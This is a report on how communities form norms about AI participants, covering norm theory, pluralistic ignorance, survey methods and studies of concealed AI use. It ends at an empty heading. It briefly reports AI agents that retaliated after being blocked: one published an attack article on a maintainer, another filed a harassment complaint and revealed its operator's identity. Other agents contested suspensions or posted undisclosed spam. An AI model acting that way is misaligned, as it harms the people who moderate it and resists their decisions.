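# How Social Norms About AI Participants in Human Communities Form, Tip and Can Be Changed

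## What a social norm is and what counts as an AI participant

Forums, encyclopedias, software projects and workplaces are deciding whether to allow AI systems and AI-written text. In early March 2026, volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia noticed that a new account, TomWikiAssist, was creating articles that read like a chatbot's work. The account replied that it was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without a person directing each step, and an editor blocked it. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, about a week later the account posted a formal complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment.

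The editors could point to a written rule, since Wikipedia already prohibited articles that a language model had generated from scratch. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent was blocked because its new articles lacked approval. But the rule did not settle the whole argument. Editors disagreed over whether an older rule against "bot-like editing", which dated from a time when bots could be recognized by their speed and volume, applied to an agent that kept a human pace. Where the written rules gave no clear answer, editors relied on their sense of what Wikipedians do and what other Wikipedians will tolerate.

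### Norms, conventions and rules

A social norm is a way of behaving that people follow because they believe others in their group follow it and approve of it. This definition condenses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough of the group behaves that way. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of the group thinks people ought to behave that way and may punish those who don't.

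The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that people may have different thresholds for how many others following a norm is "enough", and that they seldom know the actual number. What matters is that a person believes the group has reached their threshold.

A norm differs from a moral commitment because people's preference for following it is conditional. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri suggests asking someone who always tells the truth whether they would still do so in a world where everyone lied. The same question works for a forum member who writes every answer without a chatbot. If they would start using one after learning that everyone else had and nobody minded, they were following a norm; if not, their habit didn't depend on other people's opinions.

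A convention is a practice each person follows because they benefit from doing what others do, such as using the same word for a thing or putting the same tag on the same sort of question. Empirical expectations alone can sustain it, since whoever ignores the tag mostly hurts their own chances of an answer. Social norms tend to govern cases where doing the expected thing is a burden and people are tempted to leave it to others. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two forum members answer each other's questions, and each can either write with care or paste in unchecked chatbot output. The table ranks the results for one of them, using Bicchieri's payoffs.

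| What the two members do | Result for Member A without a norm | Result for Member A with a norm of careful writing |
|---|---|---|
| Both write with care | Second best | Best |
| A writes with care, B pastes | Worst | Worst |
| A pastes, B writes with care | Best | Third |
| Both paste | Third | Second best |

Without the norm, pasting is the better choice whatever the other person does. With the norm, pasting while the other person writes carefully drops from the best outcome to the third-best, because others now expect better and may punish the offender. Careful writing is then the best reply to careful writing, but pasting is still the best reply to pasting, so the group can settle into either state. This is one reason norms that look solid can give way quickly once support for a change passes a tipping point, the level beyond which the change spreads by itself.

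A rule is a written requirement that someone is entitled to enforce, while a norm has no official enforcer. Sanctions for breaking a norm, meaning any penalty that others impose, range from gossip and cold replies to ostracism, and sometimes nobody imposes any. A rule can exist without a matching norm, and the reverse is also true. Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* describes a country where the law forbids bribing officials and many people privately condemn bribery, yet it is widespread and tolerated.

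The opposite gap, a norm without a matching rule, appeared in September 2026 on Toot Wales, a server on the social network Mastodon. According to jaz (2026), who helps run the server, an AI agent tried to create an account and then appealed against its suspension. The agent went through the activities that the server's policy prohibits, such as mirroring content and automated hashtag posting, and argued that it had done none of them. It may well have been right. The irritation in jaz's post suggests that the real objection was to a machine holding an account and arguing its case like a member, which the policy's list did not cover.

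A private attitude is what a person thinks is right, whatever others think. A second-order belief is a person's belief about what others think, so Bicchieri's normative expectations are second-order beliefs. Bicchieri predicts that when the two conflict, people will act on the second-order belief, and cites findings in social psychology that personal convictions often fail to predict behaviour. A group can therefore keep up a norm that most of its members dislike, as long as each of them mistakes the others' compliance for agreement.

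Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues would not call that a norm. Their 2013 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Bicchieri's, requires that a significant proportion of the group actually hold the attitude in question and that a significant proportion know this. On their view, a requirement that almost everyone privately rejects is a shared mistake rather than a norm. Bicchieri's usage is more practical for a moderator, because the mistaken belief still changes what members post and whom they reproach. But Brennan and colleagues are right that obedience alone is weak evidence of what a community values, which is easy to forget.

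### What others do and what others approve of

The beliefs that support a norm can also conflict with each other. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what most people approve or disapprove of. Because people can only act on what they perceive, this report uses both terms for beliefs. A descriptive norm is what people believe others in the group do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe others approve of. These closely match Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations.

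In one of the littering experiments, the researchers either scattered litter over the floor of a hospital parking garage or swept it clean, put a handbill on each windscreen, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. In the littered garage 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. General disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, but visitors saw different evidence of what other people did there. In half the trials an accomplice dropped a handbill in front of the visitor to draw attention to the state of the floor, and the gap widened to 54% against 6%.

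Seeing the researchers' accomplice litter in a clean garage seemed to make visitors litter less (6%, against 14% when the accomplice only walked by). Cialdini and colleagues argued that the littering reminded visitors how clean everyone else kept the place, but the drop was too small to be statistically significant by itself. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the norm. So it would be rash to assume that one conspicuous chatbot post in a human forum strengthens members' resolve to write for themselves.

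With AI, the descriptive and injunctive signals often differ. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) sent to SwiftTerm, the software library he maintains, now involve AI in some way. A newcomer who reads that learns that AI use is common among contributors, but not whether the people who review the code welcome it.

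### Four kinds of AI participation

An AI participant is an AI system that posts, edits, speaks or listens in a space made for people, whether openly or covertly. An AI-assisted contribution is one made under a person's name but partly or wholly produced by AI. An autonomous agent acts in a community without a person approving each action. Arguments about "AI" in a community often mix these up. Most cases can be sorted by asking whether a person approves each action and whether the community knows about the AI's part.

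| | AI's part disclosed | AI's part not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each action** | Disclosed assistance | Undisclosed assistance |
| **No person approves each action** | Disclosed agent | Undisclosed agent |

De Icaza's own article is a case of disclosed assistance, since he tells readers near the top that he had an AI tool, Antigravity, fix his English. The Wikipedian's account of the TomWikiAssist affair includes a similar disclosure that Claude, the model behind the blocked agent, helped organise the author's notes and copy-edit the text.

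*Community forum moderation* (2026), an advice column on the small blog computer etiquette, tells a typical story about undisclosed AI assistance. A forum moderator took down a new member's post that appeared to be AI-written, politely explaining that the forum prioritised "human-authored" conversation, and the member protested. The story comes from one anonymous letter, and the moderator was judging by style, which is usually all a moderator has. Such judgements can be wrong. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) repeats a software maintainer's account of pressing a suspected AI agent and finding that it was a person.

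TomWikiAssist was an undisclosed agent until 6 March, when it stated on its user page that an AI agent operated the account. Wasser, who maintains a tool for crediting contributors to software projects, recently banned an account that had not disclosed being an AI but, in her view, "was clearly an agent". Within hours, it had posted frivolous reviews and submitted dozens of pull requests for issues that nobody had yet assessed.

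Approval comes in degrees, which the table doesn't show. De Icaza describes contributors who copy a reviewer's objections into a chatbot and paste back whatever comes out. A person submits each reply, but nobody has judged its content. The plotting library matplotlib has a rule that addresses this problem. It requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that human must be able to demonstrate an understanding of the changes, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), written by one of the library's volunteer maintainers.

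AI note-takers in video meetings fit the table badly. One person invites the note-taker, which listens, transcribes and sends a summary afterwards. The inviter approves its presence once and none of its individual actions, so it counts as an agent. Its name in the list of attendees discloses it to anyone who looks. But the other attendees may resent that one colleague decided for all of them. For any AI participant, it is therefore worth asking who let it in and whether that person was entitled to.

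### Why a community may accept one kind and refuse another

Which kinds of AI participants a community accepts depends on what it is trying to protect. On 20 March 2026, two weeks after editors first flagged TomWikiAssist, Wikipedia adopted a broader policy. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that it prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to copy-edit their own writing or help with translation. A generated article is prohibited even if the editor discloses it or checks it carefully. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the text itself, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) gives the aim as a "purely human-written corpus". Wikipedia still accepts machines in other roles. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, notes that bots may edit there if their operators disclose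 them and community editors approve them.

Matplotlib protects something else, its reviewers' time. Its rule leaves room for AI-written code that a person understands and can defend, and shuts out an agent working alone, however openly. When an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change in February 2026, closing the request was, for the maintainer, routine. (The agent then published an article attacking him.)

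Some projects go further and refuse all code from outsiders, in part because so much of it is AI-generated. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that Flue and tldraw do this while their own maintainers use AI agents to write and manage changes. So they cannot be objecting to machine-written code itself. They want to choose and direct the AI agents themselves, which they cannot do when the code comes from an outsider's agent.

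Agents also make accountability difficult. Without being asked, TomWikiAssist named the person it said was operating it, on a site that strictly forbids revealing editors' identities. Editors could not be sure whether the name was right or whom to hold responsible for publishing it.

For some people, the main loss is human company. Wasser's article reports a discussion among fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects. The organisers had expected to hear about the burden of reviewing AI-assisted code, but the maintainers kept returning to human connection. They described the pleasure of helping a newcomer through a first fix, and one had redone minor bot-generated fixes by hand to avoid crediting an agent. Labels and better code would do little to address this complaint. The discussion shows that the complaint exists, but the group was too small to show how common it is.

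These reasons for objecting to AI participants lead to different boundaries. A community that objects to deception can admit AI agents that are disclosed. One that objects to unreviewed work can allow undisclosed AI assistance if a competent person has checked the result. If members come for one another's company, even a clearly labelled and accurate AI account may be unwelcome. Any of these boundaries can be reasonable, but problems start when members object for different reasons and assume they agree.

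### An invented forum

An invented example shows how these terms differ. A forum of 1,000 members is deciding whether to admit labelled AI accounts that answer questions. The accounts would be disclosed agents, because they are labelled and nobody would approve each answer before it appeared. Privately, 60% of members would accept them, but members guess, on average, that 35% would, and 12% have publicly said they are in favour.

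The 60% measures private attitudes and the 35% measures second-order beliefs. The average member therefore underestimates acceptance by 25 percentage points, and believes that a majority would refuse when a majority would accept. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) uses the term "pluralistic ignorance" for groups whose members systematically misjudge one another's attitudes in this way. The 12% measures public behaviour. If everyone who has spoken in favour means it, 120 of the 600 willing members have said so and 480 have not.

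The figures are only partial evidence that these members have a norm against AI accounts. The average member expects most others to disapprove, which is roughly the normative expectation that Bicchieri's account requires. But the figures don't show whether members' conduct depends on that expectation. The 480 may be silent because they fear a cold reception, or because they don't care enough to post. We would need to know whether they would speak up, or vote differently, if they believed that most of the forum agreed with them.

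The figures also don't settle whether the forum should admit the accounts, because the 400 members who would refuse may have the better reasons. Members could instead overestimate acceptance. If 40% would privately accept the accounts and members guessed 65%, the forum might admit AI participants that most of its members did not want.

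## How to measure what members do, approve of and believe about each other

In the invented forum, 60% of members would privately accept the AI accounts, but the average member guessed 35%. A real forum has to survey its members to get such figures, and many surveys about AI ask only whether people use it. To learn whether members misjudge one another, a moderator needs four answers from the same people: what they do, what they privately find acceptable, what they believe other members do, and what they believe other members find acceptable. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how surveys on sensitive subjects go wrong, lists a similar set of four beliefs.

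### The four questions

If the subject were AI-assisted answers that a member has checked before posting, the questions might look like this.

| What the moderator wants to know | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | In the past 30 days, did you post any answers here that contained AI-written text? If so, how many? |
| Private attitude | Is it acceptable for a member to post an answer containing AI-written text, if they have checked it? |
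| Descriptive norm | Out of every 100 members who posted an answer in the past 30 days, how many posted at least one containing AI-written text? |
| Injunctive norm | Out of every 100 members, how many would say in an anonymous survey that a checked answer containing AI-written text is acceptable? |

When a survey asks members to guess about each other, the question has to cover the same behavior, period and group as the question about themselves. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, asked students at Middlebury College in Vermont what share of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. "Regularly" has no fixed meaning, so the accuracy of the guesses depends on which frequency of use they are compared with. The average guess was 64.5%, close to the 62.0% of the same respondents who reported using AI at least a few times a month. But about 83% of students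 in the full sample had used AI at some point in the semester, which would make the guess about 18 points too low, and about 37% used it weekly or more, which would make it almost 28 points too high.

The questions also need to name the group clearly, because "others" could mean friends, strangers or the whole country. Bursztyn and colleagues advise choosing one specific group and keeping to it throughout. The invented forum has no labelled AI accounts yet, so there is no behaviour to ask about. The moderator can still ask what members think and what they believe others think, and count how many have taken a side in public.

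A poll at the top of the forum attracts the members who are already arguing, and if it shows names or a running total, it measures what people will support in public. Privately inviting a random sample is better, though many will ignore the invitation. At Middlebury, 739 of 2,760 students began the survey. Contractor and Reyes then weighted the answers so that each major counted in proportion to its size. A forum could do the same for members grouped by how long they have belonged or how often they post.

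### Rewarding accurate guesses

People have little reason to think hard about a guess if accuracy isn't rewarded, and some will answer with what they wish were true. Accurate guesses about other members can be rewarded because the survey itself supplies the correct answer. If 58% of respondents call checked AI-assisted answers acceptable, everyone who guessed between 53% and 63% can go into a draw for a small prize. Bursztyn and colleagues consider this kind of reward easy to understand, though it encourages people to name the single figure they think most likely, so it doesn't show how unsure they are. They warn that complicated payment schemes can make answers less truthful by confusing respondents.

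Krupka and Weber (2008), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, introduced a different reward. Respondents read a description of an action, rate how socially appropriate it is, and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. This encourages them to set aside their own opinion and predict what others will take the group's view to be, while others do the same.

Krupka and Weber tried this on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with someone who has no say. Small changes to the set-up alter how much people share. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* reports that the ratings predicted these differences in sharing when the researchers combined them with a simple model of people who care about both money and norms.

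Forum members could rate the sentence "A labelled AI account answers a newcomer's question, and no person has checked the answer" on a scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. If 70 out of 100 choose "somewhat inappropriate", members believe that the forum mildly disapproves. If the ratings are spread across the scale, members may have no shared view.

Respondents who don't know what the group thinks still want the prize, so they may choose whatever answer stands out, such as the first in the list. *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (Fallucchi, 2020) tested for this and found the method reliable where people had clear expectations about proper behaviour, but more vulnerable where consensus was weaker. The 2021 journal version, which drew on more than 3,000 subjects, reached the milder conclusion that the method is robust, especially where expectations are clear. Many communities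 are still working out their norms about AI participants, so a moderator should shuffle the order of the options and be cautious about an answer that wins narrowly.

The Krupka-Weber method also cannot detect pluralistic ignorance by itself. If everyone in a forum wrongly believes that everyone else objects, they will all choose "inappropriate" and all collect the prize. To expose the mistake, the moderator has to compare the ratings with members' private answers, or pay for guesses that come close to those answers.

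### Why people under-report their use of AI

People have reasons to misreport their private conduct and opinions, and nobody can check most of their answers. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three reasons: fear of real consequences, fear of what others will think, and reluctance to admit something to oneself. A forum member might fear a ban, worry about looking lazy to the moderators, or dislike thinking of themselves as someone who needs a chatbot to write a reply. When researchers have compared answers about other sensitive behaviours with records, the errors have mostly made respondents look better. Among Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax, 85% denied it.

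In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 surveyed users (62%) said they had concealed their AI use from someone. Since they told the researchers, a person who hides AI use from colleagues may still admit it in a survey.

The best-known study of under-reporting, *Underreporting of AI use* by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, surveyed 338 undergraduates about their own use of AI and then about their peers' use. About 60% said they used it themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at 90%. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* argues that the two figures should estimate the same thing, because every respondent belongs to the population that the others are describing.

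According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that the average student uses AI, and they may not be wrong. On a campus where 60% of students use it, the typical student is a user, so every respondent could answer yes and be right. The answers about frequency are harder to explain this way. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that the median answer for other people was four to five days a week, while the largest group put their own use at zero to one day.

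That leaves open which answer is wrong. The researchers asked a separate sample of 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, and most cited shame or fear of seeming incompetent. Imas concluded that the true figure is much closer to 90%, but conceded that the researchers had no record of actual use to check it against. The students explaining the gap were also guessing about other students. One gave the opposite explanation, that a small, visible group of heavy users makes everyone else think most students are using AI. Similarly, students often overestimate how much their peers drink.

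*Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026), which used a much smaller class survey, also treats the difference between students' own reported use and the use they attributed to peers as a measure of under-reporting. This would be a serious error for a moderator looking for misjudged norms, because the gap can come from members hiding their own conduct or from members misjudging everyone else's. A moderator who attributes the whole gap to hiding cannot use it to measure misjudgement.

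### Indirect questions and their limits

A list experiment tries to protect respondents by asking only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones. Half the sample sees a few harmless statements, and the other half sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.3, the difference suggests that about half of the second group counted the sensitive statement. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this technique to ask Vietnamese undergraduates about cheating with chatbots.

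Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, could compare self-reported AI use with actual behaviour. They surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Of the 504 workers who were asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment with the other 1,996 gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Taken alone, these results would suggest that few workers were hiding their AI use.

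The researchers also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to records of the studies they had completed, and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they don't represent everyone surveyed, but about 63% of the surveyed workers also reported weekly use. If those workers behaved like the 408, about 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, even before counting less frequent users. That is three times the estimate from the list experiment.

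Concealment may not explain all of that difference. The 408 workers had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, and a language model decided which chats had contributed to them. A single mistaken match would be enough to classify someone who had never used AI on a study as a user. Others may have forgotten asking ChatGPT one question two years earlier. A list experiment can hide a person's answer from the researchers, but it can't correct a poor memory or remove embarrassment the person feels in private.

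The same records show why "Have you ever used AI here?" is a weak question about behaviour. AI assistance appeared in only 1% of the 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted ones. In a forum, too, most members could have used AI even though hardly any posts involve it. A moderator worried about reading AI-written text needs to know the share of posts that involve AI.

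List experiments are also imprecise. Sehgal and colleagues had almost four times as many respondents for their list experiment as for the direct question, yet its margin of error was wider, running from 9.7% to 18.7%. A forum with 400 respondents could expect a margin of error of about ten points in either direction. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list answers against individual records, one on tax evasion and one on voting. In both, the lists were less accurate than a direct question, apparently because some respondents misunderstood the task or did not fully engage with it.

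The randomized response technique uses chance to hide individual answers. Each respondent privately flips a coin, answers the sensitive question truthfully on heads, and says yes on tails regardless of the truth. If 20 out of 100 people say no, they must come from the roughly 50 who flipped heads, so about 30 of those 50, or 60%, have engaged in the behavior. The arithmetic is sound, but many such estimates were far off when Bursztyn and colleagues compared them with records. Using a coin can make a question seem more sensitive. Imas adds that the technique works poorly when the shame is internal.

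Indirect methods may still be useful for measuring conduct that a community punishes. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, by Reiter, Jörling and colleagues, surveyed 498 students at a large European university. Contractor and Reyes report that the study used a method designed to reduce this bias and estimated that 69% of students had used AI for university work, and 16% had used it in an exam or assignment without saying so.

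For most forums, simpler precautions will probably do more good. People tend to answer more honestly in an online form than to an interviewer. In a Norwegian experiment during the 2019 local elections, 4.2% of respondents wrongly claimed to have voted when asked by phone, compared with 2.8% online. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest opening with a short, neutral sentence, which here could be "Members differ in how much they use AI when they write". The evidence that such wording helps is mixed, and long assurances of anonymity can backfire by making people think there is something to fear.

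Showing people the comparison that interests the researcher can also distort measures of their private attitudes. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes two online studies by Zoe Purcell and colleagues. In the first, 477 British adults rated both open and secret use of AI communication tools, and clearly preferred open use, by 3.41 to 2.72 on a five-point scale. In the second, 765 Americans each rated only one of the two. Open use scored 56.9 out of 100 and secret use 53.6, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. The studies also differed in country and rating scale, so showing people only one version may not fully explain the change. Still, a forum that wants to know whether labels matter to its members should show each member only one version.

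### What surveys have found about misjudged norms

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American Prolific users in November 2024 what percentage of people in the United States had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else. The average guess was 42.4%. Of the respondents, 45.7% said they had done so within the past two weeks. Zhu and Molnar concluded that people underestimate how common the practice is.

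But their respondents were guessing about the whole country, and people who take online surveys for money use AI unusually heavily. In this sample, 72% had used a chatbot for some purpose within two weeks, whereas Contractor and Reyes cite an estimate that only 45% of American adults under 65 had ever used generative AI by late 2024. If the proportion of users who were message writers was the same nationally as in the sample, the true share would have been nearer 29%, and the guess of 42.4% would have been too high. This calculation is rough because one figure covers two weeks and the other covers any past use, but it removes most of the support for the conclusion about the public.

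The answers about friends, relatives and close colleagues are better evidence of underestimation. Respondents guessed that only 34.0% of these people had ever written messages with AI. The respondents were heavy users themselves, and it seems unlikely that their friends used it so much less. In the same experiment, people who learned only that a message might be AI-written rated its sender as if there were about a 19% chance that it was.

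Purcell and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Their American participants rated others' likelihood of using AI communication tools at 71.4 out of 100, and their own at 40.4. Nobody compared these ratings with actual use, so "overestimation" is an inference from the fact that a whole group cannot be less likely than average to do something. Participants could have produced the same gap by understating their own interest.

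Contractor and Reyes also report a survey of Dartmouth undergraduates by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, in which the size of the gap depended heavily on the task. The table compares these results.

| Who answered, and about what | Guess about others | Own answers |
|---|---|---|
| US Prolific users, writing messages with AI | 42.4% (US public, ever) | 45.7% (past two weeks) |
| Middlebury students, regular use for schoolwork | 64.5% | 62.0% |
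| Dartmouth students, frequent use to explain difficult concepts | 72.3% | 66.4% |
| Dartmouth students, drafting essays | 63.4% | 17.0% |
| US adults in 2021–22, likelihood of using AI communication tools | 71.4 out of 100 | 40.4 out of 100 |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers compared. When a use of AI is respectable, such as having a concept explained, students' guesses about their peers' use nearly match what they report about their own. The two differ more for essay drafting, which many students regard as cheating. We would expect this gap if students hide disreputable uses, but also if stories about cheating spread faster than stories about studying.

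Timing may also matter. Purcell and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were widely used, when people could easily imagine others adopting them but few had done so. Adoption then rose quickly, and beliefs that lag behind a fast change will be too low. Benchmarks go out of date just as fast. Yan (2025), in *What the Data Really Say About Americans' AI Use*, reported in July 2025 that 51% of Americans never used AI for personal activities and that 58% of employed adults never used it at work. A moderator shouldn't treat those figures as current or assume that a forum's members resemble the public.

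People can also misjudge how much others approve of AI. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, combined an online survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments of about 250 each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive other people were about AI, and this lowered their own intention to adopt it. A student can overestimate both how many people use AI and how many disapprove of it. The survey should ask about conduct and approval separately, because a community with both misperceptions would need a different correction for each.

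### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Even when the questions match and everyone answers honestly, the difference between a group's real opinion and its average guess tends to overstate how badly members misjudge the group. People who are unsure of a percentage guess closer to the middle of the scale, so their guesses are too low for common things and too high for rare ones, whatever the subject. The limits of the scale add to this, because someone estimating a share that is really 95% can guess fifty points too low but only five points too high.

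A forum can measure how much its members overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones by asking them about opinions whose true shares it already knows from an earlier private poll. Suppose 80% of members support the ban on advertising and the average guess is 65%, while 10% want to abolish reputation scores and the average guess is 25%. The true shares differ by 70 points and the guesses by only 40, so each additional point of real support adds about 0.57 points to the guess. For an opinion that 60% of members hold, the expected guess is 25 plus 50 × 0.57, or about 54%.

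Members guessed that 35% would accept the AI accounts, but the true figure was 60%. About 6 points of that 25-point gap are the error this forum would make about any opinion that popular. The remaining 19 points are error specific to AI accounts.

The size of the correction depends on the true share. On these figures, guesses are accurate when the true share is 45%, too low when it is higher and too high when it is lower. If the example is reversed, so that 40% would accept the accounts and members guess 65%, the expected guess is about 42%, and 23 points of the 25-point gap remain after the correction.

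Two items are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to rely on, because one odd question would change the slope of the whole line. Half a dozen would be safer, and they should concern opinions, because members may be better at guessing conduct they can see. Hedging could turn a true share of 17% into a guess of perhaps 30%, but it could not by itself produce the 63.4% that Dartmouth students guessed for essay drafting.

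The correction is also only as accurate as the private answers it uses. Some members may have said they would accept the AI accounts because they thought the moderators wanted to hear it. If the true share who would accept them is 50%, the expected guess falls to about 48% and the misjudgement to 13 points.

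## Why private views on AI and public behaviour differ

Even after the correction for cautious guessing, members of the invented forum underestimated acceptance of the AI accounts by about 19 points. A survey can reveal such a gap without showing its cause. Members may have drawn the wrong conclusion from what they see of one another, or they may correctly expect trouble if they speak up. Most research on the first possibility concerns subjects other than AI, while the recent experiments on AI use mostly support the second.

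### The Princeton drinking study

The classic demonstration of pluralistic ignorance is four studies of student drinking that psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project on simulating research participants with AI agents, reconstructs three of them. In one, 132 Princeton undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On average, they rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which could be true of any one of them but not of the student body as a whole.

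Prentice and Miller then asked 242 students to rate their friends too, and varied whether students rated themselves or others first, to check whether question order was causing the gap. The gap appeared again, and students thought that even their friends were more at ease than they were. Over a semester, men's attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly thought was the norm, while women's did not. In a final study, the researchers asked 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs. Students who thought their own view was further from the average student's were less willing to act on it and reported feeling more alienated.

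Students may have told the researchers they were uneasy because it sounded responsible. If so, some of the error is in what they said about themselves. Surveys of AI use have the same weakness. But the men's change over the semester is harder to explain this way, because their answers moved towards the view that sounded less responsible.

People can make this kind of mistake even though they also tend to assume that others think as they do. Miller's later review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, explains why. Suppose the 600 forum members who would accept the AI accounts guess that 45% of the forum would, and the 400 who would refuse guess 20%. Each group's guess leans towards its own opinion, but the average guess is 35%, which is 25 points below the true figure of 60%.

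### How a group comes to misjudge itself

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, separate several causes that researchers in different disciplines have mostly studied in isolation. One is that people who expect a hostile reaction keep quiet, so others hear their view less often and become more reluctant to voice it themselves. Gavrilets and colleagues cite a study of Republicans who support childhood vaccines, who are a majority in their party. When these supporters saw an online discussion dominated by the anti-vaccine minority, they expected conflict and took less part. The 480 silent supporters in the invented forum could be in the same position.

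Preference falsification, or publicly supporting a view one privately rejects, distorts apparent opinion more than silence does because it adds false support for the other side. A student who dislikes heavy drinking may claim to enjoy it to fit in. Similarly, a forum member who drafts answers with a chatbot might join in complaining about chatbots. A moderator could detect this by comparing anonymous survey answers with the balance of public posts, but unless the answers were linked to names, the comparison would show only a gap across the whole group.

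People can also misread one another when nobody is trying to mislead. Miller's review gives the example of a lecture that has confused most of the class. Students don't raise their hands because they are afraid of asking a stupid question, but they assume the others don't because they understand. This mistake depends on students being able to see each other. Similarly, a forum member may scroll past a labelled AI answer because they are too tired to object, but take everyone else's lack of objection as approval.

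In a large group, most people hear from only a few of the others, and those few may be unusual. In a 1972 study of Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The researcher attributed this to a conspicuous minority of the most liberal students and staff. Studies of prisons found that guards and inmates also overestimated how hardline their peers were, because the hardliners on each side tended to appoint themselves spokesmen. Software that ranks posts by the reaction they provoke can make the views people see even less typical. On many forums, a newcomer's idea of what "people here" think about AI probably comes from a few long threads by members with strong opinions.

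A moderator who knows which of these causes applies will have a better idea of where to look. But the first two depend partly on people's fear of a bad reaction, and that fear may be accurate.

### What workers lose when others can see them use AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports a field experiment on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After a worker chose a category for an image, an AI system that was right 85% of the time gave its answer, and the worker could switch if the two differed. An HR specialist then scored the workers, and Almog offered about 30% of them a second session at double pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the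 workers knew this.

Workers whose reliance on AI was hidden switched from their first choice on 30.5% of the images, compared with 26.2% for workers whose reliance was visible. Accuracy was 79.1% in the hidden group and 76.4% in the visible group. The observed workers spent about two seconds longer on each first choice, but their first choices were no more accurate, and they were no better at telling which of the AI's suggestions to reject. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the unobserved workers' switches in the data, their benefit from the AI dropped to almost exactly the observed workers' level.

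Everyone had been told in the instructions that the specialist would judge only how accurate each worker was likely to be at the same AI-assisted task. Some workers also learned that the specialist already knew about their good record, and this made no difference. To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a compliment to appear in their public feedback. Among those told that the feedback would show whether they had used more AI than average, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the unobserved workers.

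To test whether workers were right to expect a penalty for relying on AI, Almog asked 93 returning workers, all from the observed groups, to score 20 real profiles of other workers. They earned more if they ended up with an accurate partner. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Among the 70 evaluators whose scores showed a statistically significant effect of AI reliance, 69 penalised it. People much like the workers did impose the penalty they expected, so their fear was not simply a misperception.

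The observed workers may still have overestimated the penalty. By the evaluators' weights, relying on AI 4.3 points less added about 1.5 points to their scores, but their 2.7-point drop in accuracy took away about 2.7. On average, they would have scored about a point higher if they had behaved as though nobody was watching. This calculation is rough because the weights come from fellow freelancers rather than the HR specialist, and chance could account for a difference that small. Still, it suggests that people can be right that a penalty exists and give up too much to avoid it.

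A penalty does not prove that evaluators were unfair. Someone who reached 80% accuracy with little help probably started with better judgment than someone who reached it by switching often, and evaluators may have expected that judgment to matter in the next session.

### Who imposes the penalty, and when

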